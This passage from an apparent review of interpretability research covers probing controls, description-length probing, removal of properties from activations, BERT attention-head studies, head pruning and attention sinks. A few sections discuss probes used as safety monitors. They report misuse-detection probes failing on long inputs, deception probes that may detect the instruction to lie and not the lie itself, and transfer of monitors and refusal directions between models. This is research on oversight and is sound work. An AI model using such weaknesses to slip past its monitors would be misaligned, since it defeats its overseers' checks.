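The large probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise random labels almost as well as it could predict real ones, so its extra accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but the hidden layer could be shrunk to 10 units with almost no loss of accuracy.

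Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech, its second layer 96.6%, and an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors 96.3%. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Its small lead in accuracy over the untrained network therefore doesn't show that it learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned from context.

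A probe can do well on one criterion and poorly on the other. In a test of finding the word that each word attaches to in the parse tree, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%. But the probe with the hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the control version, so its selectivity was −0.7. Its higher accuracy on the real task may come from finding structure that the simpler probe missed or from memorising more, and selectivity alone does not show which.

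A more basic problem is that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the ordinary classifier with prompts and found that this method scored 74% on random tags and 94% on real ones. It therefore ranked worst on selectivity, although in the paper's other tests it was the probe least able to learn a task by itself. Random tags depend on word identity, which the model's activations contain, so the control does not isolate what the probe contributes. Selectivity is a useful warning that a probe could have memorised its answers, but it cannot be used to correct the probe's score.

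Researchers still use this kind of control, now adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, into another run. Probes then predict which copies will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so position cannot explain the whole result.

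### Measuring the effort in bits

Both controls depend on choices such as the size of the probe and the amount of data it gets. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the effort directly. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to reconstruct all the labels.

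In their "online" version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block, each of the K possible labels costs the same, log₂ K bits. Both sides then train an identical probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

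where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. With 45 tags, a label in the first block costs about 5.5 bits. Once the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5, a label costs 1 bit, and at 0.99 it costs about 0.015 bits. A probe that becomes accurate after few examples therefore produces a much shorter code than one that reaches the same accuracy only at the end.

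Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, so accuracy ranked the meaningless task higher. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real tags. On the first LSTM layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real tags 96, while a code that ignores the activations would take about 5,100. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight cases and code length in none.

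Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment on parts of speech, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. A different method of calculating code length, which directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results throughout.

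Description length is a better measure of ease than accuracy because it accounts for both the probe's complexity and the amount of data it needs, and researchers don't have to fix either in advance. It still depends on the family of probes and the training procedure, and a short code has no bearing on whether the model uses the property.

### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the claim of presence is close to empty. Let S be a sentence and T a label such as a part of speech. BERT computes its activations from S alone, so, like the layers of an image network, they cannot contain more information than their input. If BERT also never gives two different sentences the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The two facts together give

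I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

where I is mutual information. The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal too. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text does. The argument also applies to an untrained network that keeps all sentences distinct, which is why good scores on random networks should not surprise anyone.

A second conclusion contradicts the advice to keep probes simple. Mutual information equals H(T) − H(T | R), where H is entropy and R the activation. A probe q gives only a lower bound on it:

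I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q is the probe's average loss on unseen examples. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so anyone who wants to know how much information is present should use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks on this ground. A lookup table solves a control task optimally, so selecting for selectivity penalises memorisation, and knowing that "dog" is usually a noun is part of knowing a language.

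They then estimated how much information a multilingual BERT adds to fastText, a set of static word vectors, in 11 languages. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for fastText in only five. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all 11, but by at most 12% (in English). The true gain can't be negative, but some estimates were, including −2% for Basque, where the probe had too little data to approach the bound. These results mostly show that a word's identity reveals most of its part of speech, so part-of-speech tagging is a weak test of contextual models.

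The reply to the mathematical argument is that probes are meant to test the form of the information, not whether BERT preserves its input. Form matters, as with the lion photograph and its hexadecimal code, because a later layer can use only what it can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and they close by urging the field to define ease of extraction properly. Code length is one definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes another, which reports the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, because a single score for accuracy or complexity is easy to game.

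*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to use simple probes that does not depend on the risk of memorisation. Lee and Kondor proved that if two models assign the same scores to every output, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, h′ = Ah + b. A sensible type of probe should therefore work equally well in either set of coordinates. Linear probes do, because their weights can absorb A and b, but probes restricted to a few products of individual neurons do not. Lee and Kondor showed that the only families of probes that meet this requirement with a finite number of parameters are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and Hewitt and Manning's squared distances have degree 2.

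### Properties that the task does not require

A probe may easily extract information that has no role in the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs from a large public dataset, all with main verbs in the past tense. Tense could not help a network trained on these pairs, because it never varied. They trained another network with the same architecture on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense on separate sentences.

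For a network that averages LSTM states, the probe scored 82.8% where tense had been useless and 82.9% where it had varied, compared with 50% for chance. Results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from about 82% to 61% for the same type of network. A probing result may therefore reflect an earlier stage of training rather than the task under study. But even with random vectors, networks that didn't need tense for their task scored about as well as those that did.

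In an artificial task, networks read two strings of a's and b's and judged whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. Its presence had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network tends to keep irrelevant input when it has spare capacity.

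These experiments show that a probe can succeed on a property the model does not need for its task. They do not quite show that the networks ignored tense, since a network can use a property in its computation even when doing so doesn't improve its performance. The experiments also used bag-of-words models and LSTMs, not transformers. To find out what a particular model uses, one has to change its activations and observe the output.

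### Removing a property from the activations

The simplest such change is to delete the property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this with a series of probes. One trains a linear classifier W to predict the property, then replaces every activation h by

h − W⁺W h

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. This subtracts the part of h that the classifier reads, so that W now gives zero for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so one trains a new classifier on what is left, projects again, and continues until no linear classifier beats the most frequent label.

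*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to the final layer of BERT-base and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, the model correctly predicted 57–58% of the target words when they were hidden, as in BERT's training.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property's directions |
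|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |

In the table, a probe predicts both coarse part of speech and phrase starts with about 85% accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowers the model's score by 24 points, but removing phrase starts lowers it by less than one. The phrase-start result is enough to show that a probe can easily extract information the model hardly uses. In a version of the experiment without hidden words, Elazar and colleagues also report a correlation close to zero (0.085) between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, but it covers only six properties and is weak evidence for a general rule.

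However, Elazar and colleagues show this only for the last layer. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last. When a removal test finds no effect, the result applies only to the place where the researchers intervened.

Positive results can also mislead. In the row for grammatical relations, the nominal count of 820 directions exceeds the 768 numbers in the activation. Both removals erased the whole activation, so we can't learn anything about grammar from the fall to 4.7%. The other rows have a milder version of this problem, because INLP removes many directions to make sure it has erased one property, and some of these directions carry other information.

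Newer methods remove much less. *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest change to the activations that gives every label the same average activation. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess, because its average output is the same for every label and, with a convex loss, replacing its outputs with that average cannot increase the loss.

The measured effect of removing a property depends heavily on the removal method. In one test from the replication study *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing grammatical information with INLP cut BERT's accuracy on hidden words from 57% to 17%, but removing random directions as a control cut it to 9%. Taken at face value, this would mean that the random directions mattered more than the grammatical ones. With LEACE, the targeted removal reduced accuracy to 48%, while the random control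 left it at 57%. Mean projection, which deletes only the directions that separate the labels' averages, gave 45% and 57%. The property does seem to matter to BERT's predictions, but removing it lowers accuracy by around 10 points instead of the 40 measured with INLP.

*LEACE* also repeats the test for parts of speech layer by layer. Removing this information had little effect on BERT up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. This mismatch weakens any reading of Tenney and colleagues' layer order as a sequence of processing steps.

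Even careful removal leaves two problems. First, if a property correlates with another, deleting one will partly delete the other, and the damage may come from losing the second. Second, these methods guarantee only that linear classifiers can't recover the property. A later nonlinear layer might still recover it, so the absence of an effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it. One can instead replace the information with a specific alternative and check for a specific change in the output.

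### Othello boards, true statements and user profiles

Probing became popular again after 2022, in experiments that looked for facts about the world instead of grammar. The best-known experiment used a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, each move flips any enemy discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The model had never seen a board, but a linear probe could accurately read the board from its activations once the discs were labeled "mine" and "yours".

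But how much of the board could one guess without keeping track of the flips? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed to compare every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The share of the gap between them that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

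For Othello, Garg's floor is the accuracy of a baseline that uses which player placed each disc but ignores all flips. With black and white labels, the floor is 80%. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. U is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that a probe recovers. A linear probe with 74% accuracy has U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so it offers no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe recovers 92% of the gap, so the original claim holds up only with these labels.

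The Othello researchers also tested whether the model uses the board information. They edited activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves mostly changed to ones legal on that board. This is much stronger evidence of use than any probe score, because the edit had a predictable effect on behaviour.

Garg re-scored three other well-known results, with mixed outcomes. One was Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 report that a single direction in several models separated true statements from false ones. For statements such as "fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", a classifier that sees only fragments of the text scores 97–99%, so the probe's success on them is uninformative. But wording cannot explain how the published probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish–English translations. They reached 97% on the translations, while the text classifier,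 also trained on number comparisons, scored 49%.

Probes for place names only partly outperform a baseline that uses spelling. In a study of Llama 2, the spelling of a name alone predicts much of its location in the world (an R² of 0.61), and the probes explain 63–77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. For places in New York City, the probes do no better than spelling, because many of the names contain a borough. Another study used probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and income level from the model's activations. The probes scored 94–98%, and a classifier on the text alone scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes. The model may still represent its user, but these data could not have revealed it because the text-only baseline was so high.

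Finding a direction for truth is not enough to identify deception, because a model can output a falsehood that was in its training data, and it can mislead a user with true statements. To train a deception probe, researchers need examples of the model misleading someone, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct the model to lie. The probe may then detect the instruction instead of the deception.

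### Probes as detectors

Most of the objections above matter little if the goal is only to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A monitor can rely on an activation that the model never uses, just as a doctor can recognise measles by the rash although the rash does not cause the disease. It also doesn't matter whether the probe has learned part of the task itself, as long as its answers are right. If a text classifier scores equally well, the probe is still a valid monitor, and the choice between them depends on how much computation each needs. The probe has the advantage here because the model has already computed the activations, and a linear probe adds almost no further computation.

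Detection does require the correlation to hold on new inputs, which an explanation of past behaviour does not. In January 2026, Google researchers reported that probes for detecting misuse of Gemini that worked on short inputs failed on long ones. Averaging over tokens can cause this, since ten suspicious tokens dominate an average over twenty but barely affect an average over twenty thousand. To make the probes reliable across conditions, the researchers had to both combine the scores differently and train on more varied data.

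*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of unsuitable data more precisely while studying how to move probes between models. It fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to another's and used the map to transfer a trained probe, testing this on 110 pairs of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. For a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews, versions trained directly on each model averaged 89.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

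| Text used to fit the map | Accuracy of the carried probe |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and 256 unlabelled reviews | 89.6% |

A second tool scores candidate answers to exam questions by how correct they are. When carried over by the map, it achieved only 16% of the improvement that the model's own version gave. The map had been trained on ordinary questions, including 600 from the same science exam, but without answers, whereas the tool reads a question followed by an answer. Adding unlabelled examples in that format raised the figure to 88%. The map failed here, not the original probe, but the example shows that "similar data" may need to match in format as well as subject.

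Armstrong and colleagues also derived a coverage score that predicts such failures without labels. The score is based on how much of the probe's direction lies within the data used to fit the map. Lee and Kondor used a related method to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B. It compares only the directions that the probes can detect, and it can reveal cases that the map does not cover.

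The third tool was a "refusal direction", the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. When Armstrong and colleagues added it to the activations during harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. After they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data, the carried direction had 102% of the effect of the model's own direction, while random directions had at most 1%. These results are evidence about what drives refusal. The film-review probe has not passed such a test, but it does not need to in order to serve as a detector.

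A probe's score can also fall on new data for reasons outside both the model and the probe. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, which requires working out how much the true effects differ from study to study. A probe for a quantity that depends on these differences had an R² of 0.64, which fell to 0.40 on new data with noisier studies. The noisier studies contained less information about the differences, so the ceiling on R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The model still represented most of the available information, and the share of the gap to the ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. A monitor based on such a probe would miss more cases on the noisier data, and retraining it would barely help.

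## What did researchers learn from BERT's attention heads?

Attention weights are easier to inspect than activations. For every pair of words in a sentence, each head computes a number between 0 and 1 that researchers can plot without training a probe. After BERT's release, NLP researchers searched its heads for patterns in these numbers. Their studies, together with the probing work on the same model, became known as BERTology.

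*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed over 150 of these studies, covering what BERT knows about language and the world, where in the network that knowledge is located, and whether the model needs to be so large. Many of the findings conflict. BERT usually prefers the correct verb form even when a distracting clause separates the verb from its subject, but in another study its predictions stayed the same when the researcher shuffled the words or removed the subject. Rogers and colleagues concluded that BERT's knowledge of syntax is either incomplete or, more likely, unnecessary for its tasks. They also noted that far fewer papers had studied what knowledge BERT uses than what knowledge it has.

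### Scoring a head against a parsed sentence

The base version of BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word that the head weighted most as its prediction, then checked these predictions against linguists' parses of newspaper text. They ignored the marker tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text.

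In "The chef tasted the soup", a head that tracks direct objects should give the most weight to "tasted" when it attends from "soup". But a rule that always picks the word two places to the left would also get this right. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-distance rule for the same grammatical relation. In "The chef tasted the very hot soup", the two-place rule picks "very", so a head must respond to more than position to pick "tasted".

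Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They used a different corpus, ignored the direction of each link, and added a copy of the network with random weights as a second baseline. The first two columns of figures below are from Clark and colleagues, and the other three from Htut and colleagues.

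| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | Fixed offset | Random weights, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8% | 40.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 11.8% |

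The results for determiners and direct objects are strong. For adjectives, the best head has a high raw score but is only slightly better than a rule based on position. Picking the best of several hundred heads inflates every score somewhat, but the random network's best heads, picked the same way, never exceeded 17% on these relations.

Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. For a mention such as "she", the head gave the most weight to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based program was right 69% of the time. BERT had been trained only to predict missing words and judge whether two passages belong together, so its heads developed this behaviour without training on this task or on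 parsing.

### No single head parses a whole sentence

When Clark and colleagues scored heads on all relations together, the best head picked the correct word only 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

Htut and colleagues looked for a general parsing head in another way. They treated the attention weights as strengths of possible links between words and had an algorithm choose the tree with the greatest total strength. Even when the algorithm was given the correct root of each sentence, its trees were usually only a little better than a chain linking each word to the next. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe had recovered 82.5% of the links from BERT-large's activations, so most of what BERT represents about syntax does not show up in the weights of any one head.

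Some of BERT's syntactic information is spread across heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combines the attention weights of all 144 heads and adjusts how much each head counts based on the two words being compared. For "the" and "cat", for example, it can rely on the determiner head. The probe correctly identified which word another word grammatically depends on 77% of the time, substantially more often than the same probe on a BERT with mostly random parameters.

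Rogers and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) is part of that dispute.

### Five recurring patterns

Most heads do not resemble the direct-object head. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted about 400 attention maps by hand, then trained an image classifier to sort many more. The maps came from copies of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on seven language-understanding tasks. They distinguished five patterns:

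- vertical, where nearly every word attends to the same marker tokens;
- diagonal, where each word attends to the one before or after it;
- a mixture of vertical and diagonal;
- block, where words attend only within their own sentence when the input has two;
- heterogeneous, which covers everything else.

Only the heterogeneous maps were likely to reflect grammar beyond adjacency. They made up 32% to 61% of all maps, depending on the task. This is an upper limit on the share that reflects such grammar, because a map can be irregular without being meaningful.

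Kovaleva and colleagues then used 473 short sentences to look for heads that link words by semantic role. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "he" is the person who feels the emotion named by "agitated". Two of the 144 heads gave unusually high weight to such pairs, about 0.2 on average. To test whether the fine-tuned models needed these heads, the researchers disabled them one at a time by making them give every word equal weight, and accuracy did not fall on any task.

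Disabling some other heads improved accuracy, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Disabling the entire first layer improved accuracy by 3.2 points on one task, but part of that gain may be chance because the task had the smallest dataset of the seven.

### Two ways to remove heads

Two papers from May 2019 studied the effect of removing heads more systematically. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined transformers that translate from English. The encoder, which reads the English text, had 48 heads. The researchers first identified three roles among the heads that contributed most to the translations. Positional heads attended to a neighbouring word, syntactic heads tracked relations such as that between a verb and its object, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

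To find out whether the model needed the other heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate g, a number from 0 to 1. They then continued training with a penalty for every open gate:

loss = translation loss + λ Σ_i P(g_i ≠ 0)

Training needs a smooth penalty, but the number of open gates changes in jumps. So each gate is random during training, with some chance of being exactly 0, and the penalty applies to its chance of being open. A larger λ removes more heads. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the lost heads.

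Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model trained mostly on formal text lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15, from about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. For film subtitles, removing all but four encoder heads lowered the score by 0.25. When 17 heads were left, they still covered all the roles the researchers had identified. With fewer heads, some took on a second role, and positional heads began to track syntax.

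Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. To remove head h, they multiplied its output by a mask ξ_h set to 0. In the encoder of an English–French translation model, removing one head at a time made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those the translations improved. In BERT, they could reduce any one layer to its best head without a significant loss of accuracy.

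To remove many heads at once, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

I_h = average over examples of | ∂loss / ∂ξ_h |

which estimates how much the loss would change if one turned the head down slightly. The absolute value prevents examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts. Removing heads from the bottom of this ranking, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. The most sensitive part was the attention from the decoder to the encoder, which brings the source text into the translation. Reducing its last layer to a single head cost more than 13 BLEU.

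### What redundancy implies

The two methods give very different estimates of how many heads can be removed from a model. Voita and colleagues put gates on every type of attention and removed 86 of 144 heads, or 60%, with a loss of about 0.24 BLEU. Michel and colleagues could remove only 20% from their translation model. The models differed, and only Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt. Their result indicates how few heads are enough after retraining, but it does not show that the removed heads were unused in the original model.

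Removing one head at a time can also make useful heads look useless. Suppose two heads both copy the subject's number to the verb. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both breaks agreement. Rogers and colleagues raise this problem, and it weakens Kovaleva and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on semantic roles. Kovaleva and colleagues removed two heads, one at a time, and showed that the tasks did not depend on either alone. Other heads might have carried the same information, and some of the tasks might not require it.

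Heads that were redundant after training had apparently still helped the model to learn. When Voita and colleagues trained a translation model from scratch with the same few heads that had survived pruning, it scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 28.9 for the pruned version.

It is also unclear whether the heads that matter most to a model's performance are the ones people can interpret. In the translation encoder, positional and syntactic heads were the last to be pruned. But in a study of BERT by Prasanna and colleagues, many of the heads that remained after pruning had no recognisable linguistic pattern. Rogers and colleagues, who cite that study, call the evidence inconclusive because the models and methods differed.

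### Specialised heads in later research

The idea that individual heads specialise became a starting point for later work on GPT-style models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a major paper in the circuits tradition, cites Clark, Voita and Htut. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) credits Clark and colleagues for specialised heads, and Michel and Voita for pruning, but it attributes the discovery of specialised heads to "mechanistic interpretability" and doesn't mention that the researchers who found them worked in NLP.

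Recent theory also suggests why specialisation and redundancy occur together. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which any of F hidden features can mark the relevant token. If the model has H heads, about H − F of them can be removed without much loss. With eight heads and three features, for example, about five heads can be removed, leaving one per feature.

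The same analysis identifies a drawback of spare heads. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so in this simplified model, a head that finds nothing relevant puts its weight on irrelevant tokens and adds noise. BERT can limit this noise through a behavior that Clark and colleagues had noticed in 2019.

### From separator tokens to attention sinks

BERT's input contains a marker token after each passage to separate it from the next. In the texts Clark and colleagues used, this separator appeared twice among about 128 tokens, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10 it received more than half.

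Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing, when the head's function does not apply. For example, the direct-object head attended to the verb at direct objects, but mostly to the separator at words that were not nouns. Another explanation was that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If so, heads at the separator should attend broadly to the text, but more than 90% of their attention went to the separators themselves.

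They tested this by measuring how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss. Later work by Kobayashi and colleagues, which Rogers and colleagues describe, suggests a reason. If the vector a head copies from the separator is short, even a weight of 0.9 adds little to the residual stream.

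Four years later, the same behaviour turned up in an engineering problem. A chatbot can save memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this method fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped. They measured Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better.

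| Tokens the model can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The content of the first tokens hardly matters, since line breaks work almost as well as the original words. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens "attention sinks" and, much like Clark, proposed that the model sends surplus attention somewhere harmless because the weights must sum to 1. The first tokens suit this purpose in a GPT-style model because every later position can attend to them.

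The failure also shows that a "no-op" is necessary. If the first token holds 0.8 of a head's attention and is removed, softmax spreads that share over the remaining tokens, making their weights five times as large. Small changes to the attention on a sink may have little effect, as Clark and colleagues found in BERT, but deleting the sink makes a head that added almost nothing to the output add much more.

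Clark and colleagues were clearly the first to make the observation and offer the no-op explanation, but Xiao and colleagues do not cite them. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues examine BERT and present the concentration of attention on the separator as their own finding. For similar observations they credit two 2023 papers on storing models at lower precision, one led by Xiao and the other by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort. Xiao and colleagues probably rediscovered the pattern independently, since they came to it through a memory problem. But the idea could also have reached them indirectly, because the Bondarenko paper, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), examined BERT and described its heads as trying to learn a "no-op".

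Later papers disagree about who first observed attention sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, say that researchers had observed them "much earlier under different names". They cite Clark's "no-op" and the term "null attention", which Vig and Belinkov used in 2019. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites the same two sources for the no-op interpretation. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead credits Xiao and colleagues with first identifying sinks in large language models, which is defensible only if BERT does not count as a large language model.

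### Sinks in current models

*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) explains why attention sinks make models hard to compress. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a head that should add nothing has to push its softmax inputs to more and more extreme values. This produces very large activations elsewhere in the network, which are hard to store at low precision.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested softmax's role in attention sinks by replacing it with a function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. Sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters, which is good evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 is at least part of the cause.

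Barbero and colleagues asked why models would benefit from so many inactive heads. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. They argue that this limits how much information attention mixes between tokens, since too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. They derived an upper limit on how strongly a change at one token can affect another. The calculation multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens and adds up the products. Along a path through four layers with weights of 0.5, the product is about 0.06. If the start marker takes most of the attention and leaves weights of 0.1 along the path, the product is 0.0001.

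This account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found both. They also found that the effect of changing one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further when they removed the starting marker. This result is weaker evidence, because removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. The account is compatible with Clark's, which uses "no-op" to describe what a single head does at a given word. Over-mixing would explain why training favours so many no-ops in a deep network.

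Models seem to form attention sinks in different ways. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer marks the first token as different, and a small set of neurons then gives it an unusually large activation. Repeating one word many times can trigger the same mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to particular components, but finds that other models lacking one or another of these components still form sinks, and concludes that no single mechanism is universal.

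Sinks also differ in where they occur and how much they matter. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on language tags and punctuation in a multilingual translation model, regardless of position. Punctuation marks received attention in proportion to their frequency in the training text. Clark and colleagues had suspected something similar in BERT, whose last layers attend heavily to full stops and commas. In diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps, sinks move from step to step, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that masking them does little harm.

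Developers can now train large models without sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate after each attention computation and found no sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Unlike Voita and colleagues' gates, which were fixed for each head, these depend on the current token, so the model can turn off a head at one word and use it at the next. Many current models still have sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten models that process both images and text. In seven of them, a few image tokens received between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention within the image, and whether a model had these sinks depended largely on which language model it contained.

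## Which neuron and feature methods existed for text before 2021?

By 2021, NLP researchers could also work at a finer scale than heads and layers. They could find single neurons with a recognisable function and change a model's output by setting those neurons' activations. They could also rewrite a word vector as a combination of a few readable features, and a blogger had shown how to turn vectors from the middle of GPT-2 into words. Descendants of all these methods are in use in 2026, and the best known is the sparse autoencoder.

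### A neuron that follows sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next letter), without sentiment labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's 4,096 units to predict the sentiment of other reviews. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives most weights to zero.

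In "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017), Radford and colleagues inspected the weights and noticed a single unit that seemed to track sentiment. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews, the reviews came out mostly favourable or mostly hostile, which showed that the unit affects the network's output.

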